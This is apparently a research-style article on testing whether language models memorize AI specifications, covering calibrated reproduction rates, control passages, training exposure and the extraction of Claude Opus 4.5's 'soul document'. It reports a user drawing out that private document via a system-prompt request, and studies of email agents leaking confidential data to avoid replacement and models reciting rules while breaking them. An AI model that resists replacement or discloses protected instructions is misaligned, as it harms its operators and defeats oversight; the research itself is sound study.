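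A revision may also add too little text. 2,000 tokens of new wording make 20 separate windows of 100 tokens, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Another developer's later document can supply many more controls. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is long enough to use when testing a model from 2025 on the Model Spec. But its style is a worse match. Most of the Model Spec consists of direct instructions, and many of them begin with "the assistant should". One continues "err on the side of", a stock phrase that a model could easily guess from the words before it. A document with fewer such phrases is harder to guess, so a threshold based on it would be too low. The constitution's publication date also doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen any of its text, because the text that Richard Weiss got from Claude Opus 4.5 late in 2025 may overlap with it.

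A loosely matched control can still be useful if researchers disclose the mismatch. Cooper and colleagues point out that the Sherlock Holmes stories can't have a perfect control, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write another one. They suggest using other mysteries or general English prose instead and qualifying the claim accordingly. For a specification, another developer's document is probably best used as a second set of controls, to check whether the result depends on the first.

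The tester can also write new clauses in the style of the specification, as many as the test needs. If these clauses stay offline until the test is over, no model can have trained on them. However, the style is hard to match. An awkward imitation is harder to guess than the original, which lowers the threshold. Clauses written by a language model may be blander and easier to guess, especially if the model under test wrote them, which would raise the threshold. A human or model writer may also accidentally copy a sentence from the specification, so these controls need the same search for near-duplicates.

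A tester can check any of these sets by scoring the candidates and controls with an older open model, such as Llama 2 13B, which predates the first Model Spec. That model can't have memorized either set, so both should get similar scores. If the candidates score clearly higher, they are easier to guess, and the tester should look for better controls.

Training may still raise the scores of the model under test on both sets by teaching it the specification's house style. The model might learn that rules begin with "the assistant should" and end with an exception for the user's wishes, without memorizing any particular rule. The new clauses then become easier to guess too, which raises the threshold, so the test finds less memorization. This is the right outcome for a test of exact wording, but it means that a model trained heavily on the document can have a low calibrated rate.

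A census suits a specification better than the conformal test does. A specification is a fixed document, and the tester can score every clause, so there is no larger population to make estimates about. Clauses from the same section also tend to pass or fail together, and clauses added in the same revision may too, so the candidates and controls are not really exchangeable. The census needs no assumption about sampling, but it still needs a well-matched control document. The conformal test gives a rough idea of how often guessing alone would produce such scores.

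### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has a model with public weights and a specification of about 15,000 tokens that is older than the model. Starting a new window every 50 tokens gives 300 candidates, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester writes 299 new passages that match the candidates in length and style, keeps them offline, and sets a target false-positive rate of 1%.

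With 299 controls, $K = \lfloor 0.01 \times 300 \rfloor = 3$, so the threshold is the third-highest control score. The certified rate is 3/300, or exactly 1%. If the three highest control scores are 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0006, the threshold is 0.0006. Four candidates might then have the following p-values.

| Candidate's probability | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
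| 0.31 | 0 | 1/300 = 0.33% | Memorized |
| 0.001 | 2 | 3/300 = 1% | Memorized |
| 0.0006 | 3 | 4/300 = 1.33% | No claim |
| 0.00001 | 40 | 41/300 = 13.7% | No claim |

In total, 48 of the 300 candidates score above the threshold, which is 16%. Subtracting the certified rate gives the calibrated memorization rate:

$$\hat M = \frac{48}{300} - \frac{3}{300} = 15\%.$$

If the candidates were independent, the 95% interval for this rate would be 11.0% to 19.6%, accounting only for the sampling of candidates. The controls add uncertainty because the true false-positive rate of such a threshold lies between about 0.2% and 2.4% for 95% of possible control samples. Subtracting 2.4% instead of 1% would still leave a rate of 13.6%.

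Unlike the test, the scores show which of the 48 claims are least reliable. The candidate with a probability of 0.31 is at about 500 times the threshold, while the one with 0.001 is at less than twice the threshold. Even if the model had memorized nothing, a test at the 1% level would flag about three of 300 candidates. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, the tester would need 5,999 controls.

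A less demanding goal is to limit the expected share of false claims among all claims. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and finding the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest is at most $r\delta/J$, where $J$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the acceptable share. For $r = 48$, $J = 300$ and $\delta = 10\%$, the limit is 1.6%. All 48 p-values are at most 1%, so the procedure keeps all 48 claims. It assumes independent passages and scores without ties, so the result is only approximate for a single document.

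Next, the tester looks up the highest-scoring controls and finds that the top one accidentally repeats a sentence from an old usage policy. Removing it leaves 298 controls, so $K = \lfloor 0.01 \times 299 \rfloor = 2$. The second-highest remaining score is the same 0.0006 as before, so the same 48 candidates pass, now at a certified rate of 2/299, or 0.67%. The calibrated rate rises slightly to 15.3%.

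For the census, the tester sets the threshold by rounding the highest remaining control score, 0.004, up to 0.01. Suppose 39 candidates exceed it. Their suffixes don't overlap, and each contains 50 of the document's 15,000 or so tokens, so together they cover about 13% of the document. The tester can report that the model produces this 13% more readily than anything in the control set, but can't give an error rate for that figure.

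All 48 of the original claims also meet the 2026 definition of extractable memorization with a budget of 100,000 queries, since each has a probability well above 0.003%. A smaller budget, such as 20 samples per clause, would miss many of them, because a suffix would then need a probability of about 14% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

If the same model were available only through an API, the tester could use the number of matches in those 20 samples as the score. Most passages would probably score zero. If no control matched, even one match would give a candidate the lowest possible p-value, 1/300.

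## What a reproduction rate says about training exposure

A calibrated rate of 15%, as in this example, is good evidence that the model learned some of the specification's wording in training. It doesn't show how often that wording appeared in the training data, at which stage the model trained on it, or whether it came from the document itself or from other texts that quote it. Each question needs further evidence, and an outsider can answer some of them only roughly.

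### Whether the model trained on the text

*FictionalQA* (2025) provides further evidence that long exact matches rarely happen by chance. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of fictional documents and ordinary web text, then tested whether the models could generate the last 50 tokens of each document. Before training, the models got almost none right. With enough repetition, the strongest models reproduced the ending of every training document, but the rate for held-out fictional documents stayed near zero. Learning the documents' style was therefore not enough to produce a 50-token match. However, invented stories are harder to guess than a specification's stock phrases.

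A low rate is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. *Apertus* (2025) trained two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data that included passages from Project Gutenberg books inserted up to 128 times. Neither model reproduced the passages, even when given prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. Both were trained with Goldfish loss, which skips some of the tokens in each passage so that the model never learns to predict them from that passage. In a verbatim test of such a model, a text that occurred 128 times can look the same as one that never occurred. Outsiders seldom know whether a commercial developer uses a method like this.

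A low rate may also be temporary. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that later fine-tuning can make a model recall books from its pretraining data that it had barely reproduced before.

Recall also varies during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk picked sequences that a small OLMo 2 model had memorized at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and tested the same sequences at other checkpoints. The model completed the largest share at the checkpoint they had used to pick the sequences. A tester who chooses clauses because one version of a product reproduced them will probably find a lower rate in the next version for the same reason, even if the training data hasn't changed. Choosing the clauses before testing either version avoids this.

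### How many copies the training data contained

The best-known results on repetition come from Carlini and colleagues, who tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. They grouped training sequences by how often each one occurred, from 2 to about 900 times. The share $R$ that a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of the number of copies $n$:

$$R \approx a + b \log_{10} n.$$

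The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Under this formula, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. The same kind of relation held for prompt length and model size. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, so going from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters would add about 13. GPT-2 models, trained on other data, did not improve with size on the same sequences, so better guessing by larger models can't explain the trend.

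These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small by current standards, and the sample deliberately included many highly repeated sequences. Carlini and colleagues also found that the pattern was more complicated across model families.

Another weakness is that frequent texts differ from rare ones in other ways. Software licenses, for example, are both common and formulaic, so a model might reproduce them easily for either reason. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning how often each text would occur. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on the ordinary data and another on the same data with added book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions. They inserted most of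 these texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the zero-copy texts serving as controls. They first removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text, so the counts should be close to exact.

*Hubble* found that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training data. For example, a model is more likely to memorize a password that occurs once in a small dataset than in a large one. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one copy per 6.25 billion tokens. Matching that frequency takes 80 copies in 500 billion tokens and 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount of data used for Llama 3. The figure of 2,400 is only an illustration, because the *Hubble* models were trained on far less data than Llama 3, and larger models also memorize more.

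The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the added texts placed in different phases of pretraining, and found that a model can forget a text if no further copies follow. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early. In *Apertus*, passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed slightly better memorized than those from the next 3 trillion, but recall was at baseline for both groups, so this is weak evidence against the *Hubble* result. If forgetting works the same way in commercial models, a few copies of a specification late in training could leave as much recall as many copies early on.

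An exact match doesn't require many copies of the text in the training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) divides the memorized sequences of the Pythia models into those that occurred at most five times in training and those that occurred more often. Both groups contain examples, so a model could reproduce one clause exactly even if only a handful of web pages in its training data contained it.

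How recall grows with the number of copies also depends on the training method. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (Von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary left-to-right training with training to fill a gap using the text on both sides. With gap-filling training, exact recall grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies rather than to its logarithm. The gap-filling models more often recovered short or partly correct stretches, while the ordinary models more often assigned high probability to long exact ones. Which type of model seemed to have memorized more could therefore depend on the length of the suffix.

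The two curves differ so much that any estimate of the number of copies is useless. Suppose a model reproduces 5% of the passages that occurred 10 times, and 20% of a specification. If recall grows in proportion to the number of copies, the specification occurred about 40 times. If recall grows by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in copies, it occurred about 10,000 times.

### Why one rate leaves too many unknowns

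The same difficulty appears in work that uses recall to estimate a model's size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, describes a model's accuracy at predicting the next word of a text as

$$\alpha = F(\ell, T, D, \theta, \lambda).$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the prefix, $T$ the text, $D$ the training data, including how often $T$ occurs in it, and $\theta$ the number of parameters. $\lambda$ covers everything else, such as the length of training and any later fine-tuning. The tester controls $\ell$ and $T$ but usually doesn't know $D$, $\theta$ or $\lambda$ for a commercial model.

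To estimate $\theta$, Nikolić assumes that very popular texts occur about equally often in every developer's training data, and that a model's size affects its recall of them more than anything in $\lambda$ does. The test uses 37 texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the U.S. Constitution, with prefixes of 4 to 24 tokens. Nikolić tried the method on 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, estimating each model's size from the others. Every estimate was between half and twice the true size.

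The method was much less precise for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion parameters, but the estimates were 667 billion for one and 198 billion for the other. Nikolić therefore uses such estimates only to derive lower bounds. The gap matters for a specification test because two models of the same total size can differ greatly in how well they recall texts that both probably trained on many times.

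The specification tester wants to estimate $D$ instead of $\theta$, and can't assume that every developer's training data contain the specification equally often. But the tester can use popular texts for comparison. If two models recall *Alice in Wonderland* about equally well but one recites much more of the Model Spec, the difference is more likely to come from exposure than from size. That model probably trained on more copies, or on copies closer to the end of training, but the tester can't tell how many copies from this comparison.

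A developer could estimate exposure better by inserting new passages a known number of times into the same training run, at the same stage as the specification. The model's recall rates for these passages would give a calibration curve for that model. This would work only if the inserted passages were about as easy to memorize as the specification.

### Which training stage the wording came from

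Both specifications are on the public web, so a match can come from pretraining even if the developer also trained on the document later. Four comparisons help narrow down the source.

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | Whether the model could recite the text before chat training | Whether a later gain came from new copies or from revived recall |
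| Models from other developers | Whether public sources are enough to produce the recall | Whether the specification's own developer added more copies |
| Publication date and training cutoff | Whether public copies could have been in the pretraining data | Whether the developer used an internal draft |
| Wording unique to one version | Which version the model learned from | At which stage it learned the wording |

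If a base model recites a clause, chat training isn't needed to explain the match. But the wording didn't necessarily come from the web, because the developer may have released the base model after midtraining that included the specification. If only the finished model recites the clause, the developer may have trained on the specification after pretraining, or later training may have brought out text that the base model had already memorized.

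To tell these explanations apart, the tester can test both models on an unrelated text that is common on the web but unlikely to be in chat training data, such as a chapter of an old novel. If recall of the novel also rises, later training probably made memorized text easier to bring out in general. If only recall of the specification rises, new copies are the better explanation. Both models need the same prompt, because a chat template can lower the finished model's score.

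Models from different developers tend to memorize the same public texts. In the books that Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues studied, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had memorized largely the same passages, and their rates for individual books correlated at 0.90 or higher. So clauses of the Model Spec that OpenAI's model and its competitors all reproduce probably come from shared web data. If OpenAI's model also reproduces long sections that no competitor can continue, but does no better than competitors on popular texts, extra exposure at OpenAI becomes more likely. But developers sometimes train models on the output of other models, so a competitor's model could have learned a clause that way rather than from a web page.

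The tester can also search public web datasets for each clause. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two datasets of about 4 trillion tokens each for the book passages in their study and found no exact copy of about 61% of them. Because almost all the books appear in well-known pirate collections, the researchers think it unlikely that the models learned the text only from web pages that quote it. For a specification, the search shows which clauses many pages quote and which occur only in full copies. A model that recites both kinds equally well probably trained on the full document. The search can't identify which copy it trained on, because a commercial developer's web data may differ from the public datasets and an exact search misses small changes in punctuation.

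If a model's pretraining data end before a clause became public, a calibrated match on that clause points to later training or to an internal draft. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4.5, which produced a long document about its values before Anthropic had published its constitution. The inference holds only if the cutoff date is accurate and the clause's wording is new.

Different versions of a clause can show which one the model learned, even if it recites neither perfectly. *Hubble* includes data for a similar purpose. Its researchers took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and inserted only one of each pair, chosen at random, to test whether models memorize the exact wording. A specification tester with access to probabilities can compare an old suffix $x_{\text{old}}$ with a new one $x_{\text{new}}$ after the same prefix $p$:

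$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(x_{\text{old}}\mid p)}{P(x_{\text{new}}\mid p)} - \log\frac{P_0(x_{\text{old}}\mid p)}{P_0(x_{\text{new}}\mid p)}.$$

Here $P_0$ comes from an older model that trained on neither version. Its ratio is used to correct for the possibility that one wording is more natural. For example, suppose the model under test gives the old wording a probability of 20% and the new one 1%, while the older model gives them 2% and 1%. The model under test favors the old wording by a factor of 20 and the older model favors it by a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 10 after the correction. A single clause can still mislead, so the tester should look for the same preference across many revised clauses.

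### Drawing out post-training data with the chat template

All these comparisons start from a text that the tester already has. Barbero and colleagues developed a way to extract post-training data without one, using the chat template. Developers usually introduce the template's special markers only in post-training, so the researchers expected that prompting a model with these markers would make it produce text from that stage. They gave the model the opening of the template, up to the point where a user's message would begin. The model then wrote a user's question and usually an answer, and the researchers searched the real training data for the most similar example.

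The test for supervised fine-tuning used OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. Prompting with the full template opening gave outputs closer to those examples than prompting with the start-of-document marker alone, with an average best embedding similarity of 0.892 against 0.857. This supports the idea that the template steers a model toward its post-training data, although the difference is modest.

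The measured extraction rate depended strongly on the matching rule. With 100,000 outputs and the common string-similarity cutoff of 0.9, the rate looked negligible. Embedding similarity with a cutoff of 0.95 gave a much higher rate. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts what can be extracted by at least a factor of ten. Many outputs had the same structure as a training example but different numbers or answer options, which lowered the string score a lot and the embedding score very little.

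That factor of ten doesn't apply to a verbatim test of a specification, where a paraphrased clause is a miss. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could recover useful training data, and a math problem is still useful if its numbers differ from the original's. They showed this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most benchmarks, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on the original data. They also set their embedding cutoff by inspecting examples. Anyone using embeddings as evidence that a model was trained on a specification would need a cutoff based on controls, because two documents about honesty can contain very similar rules.

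The method also worked for reinforcement learning. When Barbero and colleagues prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B with the start of its template, it produced some of its training questions word for word, followed by its own reasoning and an answer. Many training questions were also more probable than under the base model, with some probabilities rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The researchers don't know what causes this. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself, so there is no obvious reason for the model to memorize the questions.

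So a specification that appears only in reinforcement learning prompts could still leave some of its wording in the model. No one appears to have tested this for a published specification. The questions in the experiment were also much shorter than a constitution, and a probability of $10^{-5}$ is still too low to show up in a few hundred samples.

The template alone doesn't reliably show which training stage a clause was memorized in. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was much more likely to have memorized a fine-tuning example if similar examples were also in its earlier training data. A specification with many copies on the web fits that description, so both stages could contribute to the model's recall of a clause that appears after the template. The method also requires control over the template, so an outsider could use it on an open model but normally not on closed ones such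 as Claude or the GPT models behind an API.

### Training on documents about a specification

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies alignment midtraining to specifications. It trains a model on synthetic documents that explain a specification's rules and the reasons for them. The aim is for the model to generalize as intended from later fine-tuning on example conversations.

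In the simplest experiment, two specifications recommended the same cheeses for different reasons, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B each trained on documents about a different specification, then on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the model that had learned about affordability also preferred cheaper options in art and fashion, while the other agreed more with pro-American political positions. The conversations were the same, so the documents must have caused the difference.

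The main test was closer to real use. The model acted as a company's email agent, learned that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The specification gave reasons for accepting replacement. The table shows how often the models took the harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
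| Fine-tuning based on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents when it had large amounts of fine-tuning data that included written reasoning. The documents therefore mattered most when there were few fine-tuning examples.

Li and colleagues report these changes in behavior but no test of verbatim recall. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader asked whether the models could repeat their specification in order, and guessed that they couldn't because the training documents did not include its text. That guess is plausible for the whole text, but synthetic documents can contain some of its exact phrases. A recall test on the same models, with one group trained on documents that quote the rules and another on documents that only explain them, would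 show how much quoting the rules affects recall.

Training documents can strongly affect a model's behavior even if the model recalls little of their wording. Suppose a model has learned a rule from hundreds of documents that all word it differently. When it continues a clause about that rule, there may be ten points where it chooses between two equally natural phrasings. If it picks each phrasing 50% of the time, it produces the published wording with a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. All 1,024 versions could state the rule correctly, but a verbatim test would count only one.

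Example conversations can teach behavior while showing the model even less of the specification's wording. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits the model was meant to have, and then on synthetic chats that demonstrated them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike those in training. A developer could train a model this way on its whole specification, and the model might still fail almost every item in a verbatim test.

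### Reciting the rules while breaking them

The opposite combination also occurs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes models that assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers trained some of them on documents about a seven-clause charter that specifies which crew should get each job and never mentions cost. The competing motive was to choose the cheapest crew.

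After midtraining a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, the researchers fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. That model followed the charter 13% of the time. Yet in ordinary chat, the two models were about equally accurate about the clauses, recited the charter at similar rates, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

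Reinforcement learning produced the same split between learning the wording and acting on it. In its reasoning, a model trained on the charter sometimes quoted phrases word for word that had occurred only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the other rules or was ignoring them. Either way, exact quotations from a specification in a model's reasoning are good evidence that it learned the wording, but poor evidence that the wording determines its behavior. The experiments used a simple artificial task and mostly a single training run per condition, so commercial models may show a smaller gap.

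Measuring whether a model follows a specification requires a different kind of test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from eleven documents, including the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and kept those that a model could follow or break in a single response. For each rule, they wrote a direct request, an embedded scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it. Another model judged the responses. None of the tests asked the models to recall the documents.

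GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's firm requirements in 58 of 160 tests, or 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the constitution's firm requirements in 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them in 3 of 87. These results don't compare the companies fairly, because even models from unrelated developers scored 8 to 12 points higher on the constitution than on the Model Spec. After adjusting for this difference, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's document better than another developer's. The results also depend on the judge, and in a smaller sample GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across three judges.

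The version of GPT-4o in the study was sixteen months older than the Model Spec version used, so it can't have trained on wording that was new in that version. It still received about two thirds of the available compliance score, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, received about four fifths. Much of a specification covers behavior that developers train into models anyway, such as being honest and refusing dangerous requests, so good adherence is no evidence that a model trained on the document.

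A tester studying how recall relates to adherence should measure both for the same clauses. Even if a model follows best the clauses it recites best, memorizing the words may not be the cause. A developer may write more training examples about its most important rules, and websites may quote those rules more often. To separate the effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the exact text of selected clauses, then run both tests on each model.

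## Recovering a specification whose text is not public

All the tests so far compare a model's output with a published text. In late 2025 outsiders didn't have the text of the document behind Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic didn't publish its new constitution until January 2026. When a specification is private, a tester can only compare the model's outputs with one another.

The same matching rules still work. If $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the versions of a passage from $n$ runs, the agreement rate is the share of pairs that match within the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

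$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Lev}(y_i, y_j) \le \varepsilon\right].$$

Ten runs make 45 pairs. If nine runs are identical and the tenth leaves out a phrase, 36 pairs match exactly, so the match rate is 80%. The rate rises to 100% if the tolerance is large enough to cover the missing phrase.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 extraction

Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, describes the best-known case. On the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Richard Weiss tried to get the model to reveal its system prompt. Claude models since Claude 4 had often invented sections at the start of that prompt, so he had good reason to distrust anything unusual. Opus 4.5 several times included a section called "soul_overview", which he thought was rather specific for an invention. He regenerated one response ten times, and the only difference he found was a dropped parenthetical.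 The full document was about 14,000 tokens long.

Willison had seen the text earlier but didn't write about it because nobody had confirmed it. On December 2, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extractions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

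Askell also said that people at Anthropic called it the "soul doc", a name that Claude had clearly picked up. The nickname is useful evidence because the title in Weiss's extraction resembled it. Her statement doesn't give an error rate or identify the passages that the model got wrong.

### Why invented text can also agree

A low temperature makes a model repeat itself whether it remembers a text or invents one. Suppose a model invents a 1,000-token passage, choosing each token from two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For a memorized passage of the same length, the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001. The table shows the chance that all ten runs produce the most likely version of the passage.

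| Temperature | Invented passage | Memorized passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effectively 0% | 37% |
| 0.5 | Effectively 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Ten identical answers are therefore strong evidence of memorization at temperature 1 but almost no evidence at 0.2. Willison doesn't report the temperature of Weiss's ten runs, so their agreement is hard to interpret on its own.

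Runs can also agree on a mistake. In the earlier example of the Japanese handball player, greedy decoding gave the wrong Olympic year, so ten greedy runs would all have repeated the error. Agreement shows that a model is very likely to produce a wording, but the original may be different.

The ten runs also shared a context. Weiss regenerated a single response, so each run followed the same conversation. If that conversation already contained the section's title or part of its text, every run had the same clue and could copy from the same words. A standard formula in survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that $n$ related runs are worth:

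$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same conversation. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten runs give as much information as 1.8 independent runs, and if it is 1, they give only as much as one. The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from one conversation, because that requires comparing several.

Language models can invent the same thing in response to different prompts. They sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that many invented package names for the programming language Rust come up in several models. Of the names that came up more than ten times, 38.9% clearly belonged to other languages or platforms. One was "winuser", which comes from Windows. The models had probably learned a real name and used it in the wrong place. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds a related pattern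 in scholarly references, where a model tends to fill in a template when it is small or the topic is rare in its training data.

These results suggest that the headings and stock phrases of an invented policy document could recur, but a package name is only a word or two, so they aren't evidence that a model could invent the same 14,000 tokens again and again.

### Variations that make agreement informative

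The most useful change is to reach the same passage from different starting points. The tester can ask for the whole document in one conversation and for a single named section in another. In a third, the tester can supply a sentence from the middle of an earlier output, provided it contains none of the passage under test, and ask the model to continue. A model that has memorized the text should produce much the same wording each time, while invented wording should depend more on what came before it.

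Nikolić took a similar precaution with popular texts, running every prefix through five prompt templates so that the results wouldn't favor models sensitive to a particular phrasing. This came to 123,000 prompts per model, far more than a test of one document needs.

The tester should also use a temperature of 1 where the provider allows it. At that setting, even a well-memorized text will vary somewhat over a long output, as the 37% in the table shows. Comparing short passages instead of whole outputs solves this problem. With the same token probabilities, all ten runs would produce the most likely version of a 50-token memorized passage 95% of the time, but would almost never do so for an invented passage.

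Having different testers repeat the extraction helps if they work separately, write their own prompts and haven't read the first extraction. Someone who knows the expected text may stop as soon as an output looks right. Once an extraction is online, Opus 4.5 can still be tested fairly without web search, but a later Claude model might have learned the text from the leaked copy.

Comparing different developers' models gives a less direct check. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes an earlier study by Spracklen and others, who collected 576,000 outputs from 16 models and found 205,474 distinct invented package names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model. A passage that only one model produces could therefore be that model's own invention rather than private training text. As with a published specification, a passage that several unrelated models produce probably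 has a public source.

### Made-up documents as controls

A made-up section can serve the same purpose as the matched controls in a test on a published specification. The tester asks for a section that doesn't exist, such as "travel_overview", using the same prompt and settings as for the suspected real one. If the ten runs produce ten different texts, the settings alone probably don't explain the agreement on the real section. If the ten texts match each other as closely as the texts for the real section did, the original result is not evidence of memorization.

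A conformal test at the 5% level needs at least 19 invented sections as controls, with titles about as plausible as the real one. The tester must score refusals separately, because ten identical replies that no such section exists would otherwise count as perfect agreement. A model might also fill an invented section with sentences from the real document, which would make the control look too consistent.

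Controls are just as important when the evidence is that a text sounds right. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave models only the titles of research papers, without subtitles, and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. Another model scored from 0 to 100 how closely each answer matched a summary of the paper in meaning. Claude Opus 5 averaged 87.9 on papers from November 2025 and 52.6 on those from December.

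The sharp drop suggests that the model had learned much less about the December papers. It still scored 52.6 on them, probably in part because a title reveals a lot about a paper. Some of those papers may also have been in its training data, so that score isn't a reliable baseline for guessing. A convincing account of Anthropic's values is similarly weak evidence of memorization, because Claude could construct one from the company's public statements.

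### Comparing the extraction with the 2026 constitution

The constitution that Askell and colleagues published in January 2026 allows a partial check of the recovered text. The opening paragraph that Willison quoted in December ends with 32 consecutive words that also appear in the constitution, in a passage on why Anthropic thinks safety-focused companies should develop advanced AI. The model is very unlikely to have guessed that many words in a row, but a tester would need to check that Anthropic hadn't already published the sentence elsewhere.

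The next paragraph of the extraction matches the constitution less closely. It has "explicitly or subtly wrong values" where the constitution has "overtly or subtly harmful values". The model may have reproduced the phrase inaccurately, or Anthropic may have edited it after training.

Comparing the extraction with the published constitution can't settle whether a difference is a recall error, because Opus 4.5 was trained on an earlier version, according to an Anthropic employee's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Claude's new constitution*. The post says the new text keeps almost all of the earlier content but is more than twice as long. A passage that appears only in the constitution may be new, in which case its absence from the extraction isn't a failure of recall. Anthropic may also have cut or rewritten a passage that appears only in the extraction.

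For example, the extracted text contains a warning about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. The constitution doesn't use that term, but it tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than commands. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic rewrote the passage.

### The dispute over false memories

One commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that reinforcement learning had changed Opus 4.5's memory of its constitution. When a model draws on a memorized document to answer a question, training on that answer's score can adjust the weights that store the document. Over many rounds, the remembered text could drift toward wording that leads to high-scoring answers.

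The commenter's example is that Opus 4.5's version of the document lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, enable explicit sexual content. The commenter regards this as a false memory because Anthropic's terms of service prohibit it. Others who share this view add that the extracted text often mentions Anthropic's revenue. It also repeats some segments word for word before moving on, which the original probably doesn't do.

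Others think the original did contain the passage about explicit content. Some users report that Opus 4.5 refuses to write such content by default but agrees when its instructions say the user has permission, as the extracted text describes. The reported behavior fits both explanations, though, because a false memory could guide the model's answers just as a true one could. Defenders of the false-memory explanation argue that Anthropic had no reason to train a model to allow something its terms forbid, but a company's internal document can conflict with its terms by mistake.

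The passage fits the constitution better than the false-memory argument suggests. Askell and colleagues give explicit content as an example of something off by default, and say that operators and users can adjust the defaults within Anthropic's policies. But their list of behaviors that operators can turn on doesn't include explicit content. Anthropic could have removed it between versions, or Opus 4.5 could have added it to a list that never contained it.

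The argument about revenue is weaker. The word "revenue" occurs in the constitution, and the opening section describes Claude as central to Anthropic's "commercial success". An earlier version might have used the word "revenue" more often.

The memory could also have come from synthetic training data. Anthropic has Claude write texts about the constitution, and if one of them gave explicit content as an example, the model could have mixed that example into its memory of the original. The memory would still be false, but reinforcement learning wouldn't have caused it.

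More runs can't resolve the dispute, because a false memory stored in the weights could recur as reliably as a true one. Anthropic could resolve most of it by releasing the version or versions it used to train Opus 4.5. If the passage about explicit content is in one of them, the memory is accurate. If it isn't, Anthropic could give the same prompts to copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the earlier copy already produces the passage, it can't have come from reinforcement learning. If only the later copy does, that would support the commenter's explanation. For now, the repeated segments are probably recall errors, but an edit between versions explains the passage about explicit content at least as well as reinforcement learning does.

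### Controlled rates for specifications

As of December 2026, no research paper appears to report a controlled reproduction rate for an AI specification, whether published or private. Nikolić comes fairly close in method, testing 56 models, but only on popular texts. A developer may have measured a rate for its own specification without publishing it.

The Opus 4.5 case is strong evidence that a model can memorize long stretches of a private specification, mainly because Askell confirmed it. It doesn't establish a memorization rate, because the public accounts include no fixed list of passages and no controls, and outsiders don't have the text used in training. Askell described most extractions as "pretty faithful", which is the best public estimate of their accuracy. Anthropic could measure that accuracy by comparing extractions with the version of the document used to train Opus 4.5.
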